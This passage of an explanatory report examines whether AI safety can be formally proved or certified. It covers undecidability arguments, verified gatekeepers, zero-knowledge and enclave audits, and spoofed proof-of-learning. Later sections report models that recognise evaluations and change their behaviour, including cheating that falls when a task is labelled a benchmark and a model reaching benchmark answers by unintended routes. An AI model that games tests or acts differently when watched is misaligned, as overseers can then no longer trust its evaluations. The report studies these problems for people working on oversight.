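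Other critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Engineers usually get estimates rather than guarantees from models of physical systems, and self-driving cars do not come with proofs that they will never crash. The AI threats that worry people most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are far harder to model than cars. Even a modeller who knew the laws of nature perfectly would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

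Supporters reply that a proof needs only limits on what can happen, not exact predictions. One can show that a room will stay below 50 degrees without measuring the position of every air molecule. Supporters also expect AI to help write the models and people to audit them. The critics respond that AI has helped much more with proving than with modelling. The Signal proof fits this pattern, since most of the researchers' own effort went into the specifications.

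Supporters concede that the method works poorly for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and for problems that depend on what one particular person does. They recommend it for fields that scientists already understand well. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which dangers belong to those fields.

### A power grid

An electricity grid is a favourable case for the supporters. The generators on a typical European grid turn in step, at a frequency of 50 hertz. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, because customers are taking out more energy than the stations put in. In a simplified model, the frequency falls by about

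50L / 2K hertz per second

where L is the lost power and K is the energy stored in the spinning machines.

For a grid with K = 100 gigajoules, suppose the world model assumes that the grid never loses more than 1 gigawatt at once and that 1.2 gigawatts of reserve power always start within a second. After the worst loss, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz in that second, to 49.75, before the reserves stop the fall. A verifier could certify that the frequency never drops below 49.5 without anyone predicting which station will fail or when.

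If two stations failed together and removed 1.5 gigawatts, the reserves would be too small. The frequency would drop below 49.5 hertz in under three seconds, and the certificate would not apply. Engineers can gather evidence about P(not A) by testing the reserves and by estimating from records of past faults how likely such a double failure is. They can also install a monitor that disconnects some customers when the frequency falls too fast, which limits the damage when the model is wrong.

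Nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle, but the total demand that millions of households place on the grid is fairly steady. A useful guarantee about the grid therefore looks possible. Its weakest assumption is probably that nobody will cause several faults on purpose, because records of accidental faults are poor evidence of what an attacker could do.

### A dangerous virus

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists using AI to design a deadly virus, which DNA synthesis machines refuse to make because it comes with no proof of safety. In a similar example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system would use a world model of how molecular structures cause disease to verify that each requested sequence has a risk of harmful use below a set limit.

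Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he thinks the proof would also have to include quantum chemistry. Other critics argue that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years.

Supporters reply that it is easier to prove that a virus cannot infect anyone than to predict how ill it would make them. To infect a person, a virus has to get into a cell, usually by attaching one of its proteins to a protein on the cell's surface. A verifier could model how each protein that the sequence encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. Supporters accept that this test would also block some useful gene therapies, and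 that nobody can carry it out yet.

Even a perfect version of the test would not show that a sequence was harmless. The sequence might encode a toxin, somebody might insert it into human cells with gene-editing tools, or the virus might attack crops. The model would have to include every such route to harm, and nobody has a complete list. If modellers allowed for every possibility they couldn't exclude, the verifier might reject almost every sequence, which would make it sound but useless.

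A much easier property to prove is that a machine never makes any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues say that machines like this need no complicated specification or world model. The proof is mostly about software that compares strings of letters. It would help keep known pathogens out of the wrong hands, but it would not stop the newly designed virus in Tegmark and Omohundro's example.

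### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in a programme led by David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

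In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. It ended the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no team. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for the team to the programme's tools for modelling and proof. As a possible demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send signals that once travelled over dedicated wires.

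ARIA later cancelled its next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA considers that hypothesis disproved.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. It will start with cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme showed that verified components, including seL4, could withstand determined attacks on real systems such as a helicopter. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools improve. ARIA's 2026 funding call also invited teams to attack verified systems, which could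 expose assumptions that the proof writers had missed.

These reasons don't include a failed attempt to model a grid or a supply chain. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, and it let the existing physical projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The change is therefore not evidence that adequate world models are impossible. It doesn't support the original idea either, because ARIA cancelled the funding round meant to provide the main physical demonstrations.

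The change does weaken the political part of the plan. A gatekeeper restrains an AI system only if the owner uses one, so it offers little protection if attackers can download a dangerous model and run it without one. Tegmark and Omohundro's chips, which would not run unproved programs, would require even wider agreement, since every maker of powerful hardware would have to adopt them.

The move to software also makes the world easier to model, because a processor's instructions have documented meanings and a patient's body does not. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. She considers it an open problem how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them. For models of the climate or of epidemics, where the causes are uncertain, she suggests that verifiers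 may have to aim for "consistency" instead of "correctness". This is close to the change of wording that Smith asked for in 1985.

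## Are there safety properties that no verifier can decide?

Even a perfect description of a program doesn't let a verifier settle every question about it. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way, such as ever deleting a patient's record, and others don't, no verifier can give the right yes-or-no answer about that behavior for every program. The theorem doesn't cover how the code is written, so a tool can still find out whether a program contains a delete instruction by searching its text.

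### Run P, then delete the records

Let P be any program that is sealed off from the outside world and therefore harmless. Now build a program Q:

```
run P
delete every record
```

If a program Q runs another program, P, and then deletes some records, Q is safe exactly when P never stops, because Q reaches the deletion only if P stops. A verifier that could always tell whether Q is safe could also tell whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

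The verifier's failure is easier to see in a program D that contains a copy of the verifier V and can read its own code:

```
run V on the code of D
if V answers "safe", delete every record
otherwise, stop
```

If V answers "safe", D deletes the records, so V is wrong. If V answers "unsafe", D stops without doing anything, so V is wrong. If V never answers, D never deletes anything, so D is safe but V hasn't decided whether it is. A sound verifier therefore never accepts D, even though D is safe. The verifier's developers could add a special rule that accepts D, but that would make a new verifier, and someone could write a new D for it.

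Ordinary-looking programs can be just as hard to verify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. The program passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

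### Which rules can evidence settle?

Pérez-Acle's paper is one of three preprints from 2025 and 2026 that apply such arguments to AI. Researchers post preprints before a journal has accepted them, so independent experts may not have checked the proofs.

He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads the code and decides which ones may run. He assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory, that the rules concern only the programs' visible behaviour, and that every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. He then considers three rules and asks what such certificates could cover for each.

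| Rule | Certificates for all violations? | Certificates for all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A violation of the first rule is easy to certify. The certificate gives the step at which the program performs the act, and a checker runs the program to that step. If every compliant program also had a certificate, every safe Q would have one, and it would prove that the corresponding P never stops. A program could then decide whether any given P stops by running P while searching for such a certificate.

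The second rule is harder because a program can leak a secret by publishing nothing. If it publishes a number when given one secret but hasn't yet published anything when given the other, it may be leaking the secret or may just be slow. Under the third rule, an answer that hasn't arrived may still arrive, and a program that has answered a thousand requests may fail to answer the next.

For any sound gatekeeper, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the gatekeeper cannot certify and that is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own checker. Like D, this program performs the forbidden act only if it finds a certificate of its own safety. He built one for each of four simple checkers, and each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

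### Time limits

If a program may run for only T steps, a checker can decide whether it commits the forbidden act by running it for T steps. The checker can't always decide faster than that. If V answers before the time is up, D can use the remaining steps to do the opposite of what V predicted, so a checker that is always right must spend about T steps on D. Reading the code therefore can't always be faster than running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the forbidden act has no effect.

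Real computers also have limited memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't performed the forbidden act after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never perform the act. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

The obstacle to verifying a fixed neural network with inputs of limited size is also the amount of computation required, not Rice's theorem. That can change when the network becomes part of an agent. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that even if a language model always stops, a system that keeps feeding the model's outputs back into it may not. They suggest building in a counter that forces the agent to stop.

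### Rejecting some safe programs

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always answers and is always right, but it allows one that never accepts an unsafe program and rejects some safe ones. Engineers already use such verifiers. The Linux operating system, for example, lets users add small programs to its core through a system called eBPF, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires whoever submits a program to attach a proof that it is safe.

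A very simple verifier could accept only programs that contain no delete instruction. It would reject this one, which is safe:

```
if 2 + 2 = 5, delete every record
```

The programmer could remove the line and resubmit the program, which would behave exactly as before. The same method works for any rule against an operation that the computer can recognise when a program attempts it. The programmer can replace every forbidden instruction with "stop". The new version is always safe, and if the original was safe too, they behave identically because the original never reached those instructions. The Goldbach program can therefore be made safe to run without anyone knowing whether the conjecture is true.

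The limit therefore matters very little for such rules. A gatekeeper that may alter programs doesn't have to reject any safe behaviour, although it can't determine which of the programs it altered were dangerous. The infusion filter similarly caps the rate instead of predicting the network's output. Melo and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI systems in general, with a "judge" that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. This approach also fails when stopping is dangerous, as it could be for a pump, and it can't make a program answer every request.

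The peer-reviewed version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) concludes that developers should build systems from operations already proved to have the desired property, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. This is the best general reply to arguments from Rice's theorem, because the theorem concerns a verifier that must handle every possible program, while a developer needs a proof about only one and can choose which one to build.

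Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and rejected it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They argue that a system able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world, so methods that work only for restricted programs would be useless. But a system can run any program internally while a simple filter limits what it does externally. It is harder to specify a filter that blocks serious harm and still lets through useful advice about an epidemic, and this difficulty would remain even if every property were decidable.

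### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that change their own code. AGI here means a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction. The preprint represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. The rule can be any computable one, provided that it meets two main conditions:

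- What the next version does depends only on what the current version does, not on how its code is written.
- The rule turns at least one program that has the safety property into one that lacks it, and it doesn't give the property to a program that never produces any output.

The main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its safety status stays the same in the next version. The proof treats keeping the same status as another property of what a program does, and applies Rice's theorem to it.

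The preprint then draws the much stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current one is known to be. This doesn't follow, and the preprint's own example is a counterexample. In that example, the property is "gives an output for every input", and the rule always produces a version that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. If the current version has the property, the next one lacks it, so the answer is always "no". The undecidability in the theorem came from not knowing whether the current version had the property.

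A weaker conclusion is true for some rules. If a harmless program can write any program as its successor, no verifier can correctly decide whether each possible successor is safe. But this doesn't support the preprint's claim that only systems that have stopped changing what they do can have a lasting certificate. A network behind the infusion filter could rewrite itself every second, and the output would still never exceed 30, provided the network couldn't rewrite the filter.

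The preprint also argues that having one AI supervise another wouldn't solve the problem, because any adequate supervisor would itself be an AGI and would need its own supervisor. This objection is serious for a supervisor that has to predict everything the other system might do, but much weaker for a proof checker, which can be far simpler than the system the proof is about and doesn't need to modify itself. A developer could require each new version to come with a proof before it runs. The preprint objects that the system would have to wait for each check and would lose safe changes whose proofs were too complex. Those are real drawbacks, but they don't make lasting safety impossible to certify.

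### Can human judgement do better?

In the third preprint, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, seem at first to show that people can settle cases that machines can't. They define three terms:

- An AI system is accurate if it is never wrong when it answers, though it may say "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate.
- It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can prove the answer.

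They prove that no system can be all three. The proof uses a program much like D. In its simplest form, the program runs the AI system A on the program's own code to check whether the program always stops. If A outputs "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops.

An accurate A can't answer "yes", because that would make the answer false. Since A doesn't answer "yes", the program stops. People who trust A can conclude from this reasoning that the program always stops, but A can never give that answer. The result extends to whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that A itself always stops and never enters one. In a version with time limits, people can give a short proof but A needs almost the whole time allowed.

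The people's advantage comes from assuming that A is accurate, so if they are wrong about A, they may be wrong about the program too. A could safely state the same argument in the form "if A is accurate, this program stops". The definition of "human-level" is also very strict, since a system fails it by missing a single contrived problem.

The same construction works on people. Suppose Ana, an engineer, approves programs for a hospital, and someone submits one that deletes every record if she approves it and otherwise does nothing. Ana can't correctly approve it. Colleagues who trust her never to approve a dangerous program can see that it is safe, because they know she won't approve it. This doesn't make them better engineers than Ana. Panigrahy and Sharan likewise say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

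The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove, so human minds must be able to do things that no machine can. The usual objection is that people can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

Certification doesn't require settling that dispute. If reviewers follow a fixed procedure, a computer could in principle follow it too. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". Rice's theorem then applies to the reviewers as it does to a verifier. If they don't follow a fixed procedure, the theorem may not apply, but then there is no procedure to prove reliable. No reviewer, however experienced, can currently say whether the Goldbach program is safe.

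When neither people nor a verifier can determine whether a program has a safety property, people can still refuse the program, ask for a simpler version, or decide that a time limit is good enough. These decisions depend on what risks to accept and what the program is for, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from making them well.

### Does this matter for policy?

Some researchers think these limits should affect how governments and companies approach AI. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, and that even the best practical method will have a small error rate. Panigrahy and Sharan argue that people should understand the barriers because so much money is going into systems meant to be both reliable and as capable as humans. They add that programs that call the AI system judging them may not be far-fetched once AI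 systems are used for everything.

The opposing view is that the theorems concern worst cases that developers can avoid. Pérez-Acle's simulations partly support this. He generated 2.2 million short random programs, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that the obstruction is rare for ordinary programs but certain for programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. But random programs are a poor guide to what a capable AI system would write, especially one trying to evade a check.

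The opposing view seems right about whether developers can prove a particular system safe. The failures described earlier, from KRACK to the infusion pumps, happened because people proved the wrong property, left something out of the model or ran the wrong software, not because a property was undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues' error rate also applies only to a method that must give a verdict on every program. A sound verifier that can refuse to give one never approves a program that violates its specification, even one written by an adversary. The adversary can only make it reject a safe program, and few people need a program like D.

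Because of these limits, no regulator can promise to certify every safe system and reject every unsafe one, so the rules must cover cases that nobody can settle. If a system may run until someone proves it dangerous, the Goldbach program may run indefinitely. If its developer must first prove it safe, the program cannot run until somebody proves the conjecture or the developer removes the forbidden act.

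Pérez-Acle also advises that rule-writers who want a certificate for every compliant program should require something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Nothing the program does later can then undo its compliance, which is also a weakness, because it could publish the statement, delete every record, and still comply.

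## What can certified computation show about training and testing?

Nobody can yet prove that a chat model behaves safely, so most of the evidence about such models comes from tests. The company that built the model usually runs the tests and keeps the weights private, so outsiders must trust that it ran the tests it describes, reported the results honestly and gave its customers the model it tested. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company may be tempted to serve a cheaper model than the one it advertised.

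Certified computation can replace much of this trust with evidence by showing that a particular program, run on particular data, produced a particular result. The certificate can establish that a model passed a test, but not that a model that passes is safe.

### Proving an output without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a certain secret model, given input x, produces output y. South and colleagues' method works roughly as follows:

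1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the data. Nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same hash, so publishing it commits the developer to one model.
2. Software translates the model's arithmetic into a long list of equations.
3. The developer runs the model on x and gets y.
4. Using the secret weights and all the intermediate results, the developer's software produces a proof that every equation holds.
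5. Anyone can check the proof against the hash, x and y.

The check is fast because many proof systems turn the equations into claims that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. For example, x² and 3x − 2 agree only when x is 1 or 2. If d is a million and the checker tries one random point out of about 2²⁵⁵, a false claim has less than a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing. Further cryptography hides the weights and stops the developer from changing the polynomials after seeing the random point. The guarantee therefore has a tiny probability of error and assumes that nobody can break the cryptography.

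The developer can repeat this for every question in a test and combine the proofs into a certified score. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can ask the developer to prove that a model with the same hash produced it. The developer doesn't have to prove every answer, because random challenges would probably catch a developer that often used a different model.

These proofs usually describe a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to a fixed number of digits, because proofs about ordinary floating-point arithmetic take a lot of computation. Unless customers use the rounded copy, somebody must also show that the rounding makes no important difference.

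### What the proofs cost

South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes to prove a single output of a tiny language model, using software whose maker employs some of them. Proofs now exist for much larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for the GPT-2 family, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM. The largest model in the table is from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The hardware and the length of the text differed, so the times are only a rough guide to what is possible.

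| Source | Model | Parameters | Seconds to prove | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 | 2.7 |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 526 | – |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 | 2.4 |
| Liang and colleagues | Largest tested | 13 billion | 131 | Under 0.5 |

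Liang and colleagues estimated their figure by timing the main operations separately, on artificial data, and adding up the times. They had a graphics processor to themselves, and found that sharing it could make the work up to 70 times slower. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 3,000 tests would take about four and a half days on one such processor. Running the model without proofs would take well under a second per test.

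Liang and colleagues' proving time is for a 512-token text that the auditor supplies. Proving a long answer one token at a time takes far longer. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

*NanoZK* (2026) saves time by giving each layer of the network its own proof, which lets many computers work at once. It uses hashes to check that each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that saves time by checking less. The developer commits to every intermediate value, and the customer checks only the values along a path through the network. A single check takes about 12 milliseconds but could miss an error off that path.

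### Testing inside secure hardware

Secure hardware is much faster, but people have to trust its manufacturer. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use one to test a model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions:

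1. The enclave starts up from a published software image. The chip calculates the image's hash and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract. This signed record is called an attestation.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test code. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
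4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score.
5. The chip signs a record linking that score to the hashes of the model, questions and test code, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.

The developer can then serve customers from another enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000 on a graphics processor. Most of the 48-fold difference in cost came from using an ordinary processor, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The researchers expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the total overhead to as little as fivefold, but they haven't built that version.

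To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they compressed each weight to 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. Their protocol can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they suggest that a developer could then audit the compressed copy and deploy the original. But the attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike, and compression could change the behaviour being audited.

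The trusted base includes the chip and its manufacturer, in this case Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, for example by observing side effects of a computation or interfering with memory. An auditor could run the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that a false score would go undetected only if every chip certified it. But each extra enclave is another place from which the model or the questions could leak.

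### Proving how a model was trained

A regulator may also want evidence about training, for example that a developer excluded certain dangerous data. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover every training step. Liang and colleagues report that one such system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds per step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. Their system avoids this delay by proving only how the finished model scores, so it doesn't prove how the developer trained the model, although the paper's title includes "Proof of Training".

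Repeating part of the training takes less computation. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer sign a hash of all the records needed to repeat the training. This assumes that the same data and settings always produce exactly the same weights, but rounding differences on real hardware can change them slightly. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which tolerates small differences. The developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used between saves. A verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and rejects the record if the resulting weights differ too much from the saved ones.

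The weakness is that someone can work backwards. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and training on a number x moves w one tenth of the way towards x. An honest developer who starts at 2 and trains on 5 gets 2.3. Now suppose a thief has stolen a finished model with w = 7. The thief invents an earlier version with w = 6.9 and looks for data that leads from one to the other:

6.9 + 0.1(x − 6.9) = 7, so x = 7.9

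The verifier repeats this step, gets 7 and accepts it, although the training never happened.

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed that a similar trick works on real networks and takes much less computation than honest training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found further weaknesses. Jia had proposed the method, but the group concluded that nobody can make it provably robust without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

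*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents methods that make it harder to fake a training record. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. A network also does unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen, so the record is suspicious if a saved version does no better than usual on the data it supposedly just learned from. These checks caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning. This is good experimental evidence, but it can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

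Showing that a developer used no other data is even harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who trains first on a private collection and then on the approved data. The records of the second stage could be completely accurate, so to detect the first stage, a verifier would have to trace them back to the random starting weights. Checking every interval would mean repeating the whole training run, and the verifier would also need saved weights that companies are reluctant to share.

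### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose an auditor receives a valid certificate that a model failed none of 3,000 tests. The auditor can be practically certain that the count is right, but the model may still fail occasionally.

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a randomly chosen input. If the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p with 95% confidence, look for the failure rate that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

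(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1%. A system that answers a million requests a day could therefore fail up to 1,000 times a day and still be consistent with the certified result. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

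The tests also have to be independent. If someone produced the 3,000 questions by rewording each of 100 originals 30 times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, for which the limit is 3%.

Most importantly, the inputs in real use must resemble the test inputs. Suppose 1% of real requests are in a language the test left out, and the model fails on half of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit, even though the certificate is genuine. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

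### What a certificate cannot repair

Certifying a test score doesn't show that the test is a good one. In 2026, Anthropic corrected the scores of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, because the model had reached some answers in ways the test's designers hadn't intended. One score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. A certificate for the original score would have been valid, because the model did produce those answers. The correction was tiny, but someone had to look at how the model got its answers to know that.

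Liang and colleagues' safety check could also miss what people care about. It can certify the probability a model assigns to a refusal the auditor wrote, but a model could assign that refusal a high probability and still sometimes write a dangerous answer. Liang and colleagues warn that a certificate does not guarantee safety more broadly.

A developer can also publish only the results it likes. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.15%, which is above the limit in the example. The model has about a 1.1% chance of passing every test in a random batch of 3,000. But a developer who secretly runs 100 such batches has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one batch with no failures, and can then certify that one.

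Liang and colleagues reduce this risk by having the developer commit to the model before the auditor chooses the tests, so the developer cannot pick a favourable batch or train the model on the questions. The auditor also needs to know about every attempt, because a developer who could submit 100 models in secret could publish only the best result.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model recognises it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. The models' scores correspond to ranking a test as more test-like than a record of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best within their families. The study did not measure whether models notice a test without being asked, or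 whether they change their behaviour when they do.

Some models notice unprompted that they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. The study compared a test of whether the models respect warnings with similar situations in real coding work. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

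The models did worse in the test than in similar real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Some had misunderstood what OpenAI was testing. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The study suggests that recognising a test can make a model look less safe than it is, although the researchers could match the test cases to real ones only approximately.

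The opposite error is more dangerous. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports an experiment on a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the previous version's rate (Fable 5.1) fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

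When Anthropic audited a related model, Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

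Other studies have found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly when Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognising a test. The evidence is strong that models can recognise tests, but the effect on their behaviour seems to vary a lot between models and tasks. A model that never mentions a test may still have noticed it, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal differences between test and real prompts in all six models it examined.

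The rule of three can give too low a limit when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 600 tests are evidence about how it behaves on requests it does not recognise as tests, so the limit for those requests rises to 3/600, or 0.5%. If it recognises every test, the tests set no limit for those requests. Matching hashes can show that customers get the same weights that the auditor tested, but those weights can behave differently in a test and in real use.

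Auditors could partly avoid this problem by examining a random sample of real requests, with proofs or attestations that the answers came from the audited model. But customers would have to agree to share their requests, and any harmful answers would already have reached them.

### Between parties that cannot share a model

If a developer will hand over the weights, the auditor can run the tests without compute-intensive proofs or special hardware. Certificates are most useful when the developer fears that the auditor might leak the model, and the auditor fears that the developer might train on the questions or invent the score. Zero-knowledge proofs suit small models and occasional challenges, especially if the two sides can't agree on a hardware manufacturer to trust. Enclaves currently suit larger tests better, and can keep the questions secret from the developer even after the test.

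A certificate can also help settle a later dispute. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that has to show a court, after an accident, that the car was running the same model that had passed an audit. Certificates can also prevent honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model. Baxter's recalled infusion pumps may have had that sort of fault, and checking the software's hash at start-up could have caught it.

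## How do auditors rely on proofs and computed results?

In January 1991 a small British company, Charter Technologies, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that it had been misled by the claim that a microprocessor called VIPER had been proved to conform to its formal specification. Promoters had presented VIPER as the first microprocessor on sale with both a formal specification and such a proof. Researchers at the ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had designed the chip for uses where a fault could kill people, and Charter had a licence to exploit it commercially.

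The designers described VIPER at four levels of detail. The top level gave the effect of each instruction on the processor's registers and memory. The second gave the steps that carry out an instruction, the third was a diagram of connected blocks, and the fourth described the circuits. A proof that the circuits met the specification would have had to link each level to the next. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge used a proof assistant called HOL to prove the link between the top two levels, and later proved part of the link to the block diagram. The designers relied on simulation and other checks for the circuits.

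In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn explained that a proof connects one description with another and cannot include a physical chip or its designers' intentions. Reviewers working for NASA concluded that nobody had formally verified the VIPER microprocessor, although its designers had simulated and checked it extensively.

In 1987, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleagues predicted that a court would one day have to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. The VIPER case, which MacKenzie recounts in *The Fangs of the VIPER* (1991), nearly led to such a ruling, but Charter went out of business before the hearing.

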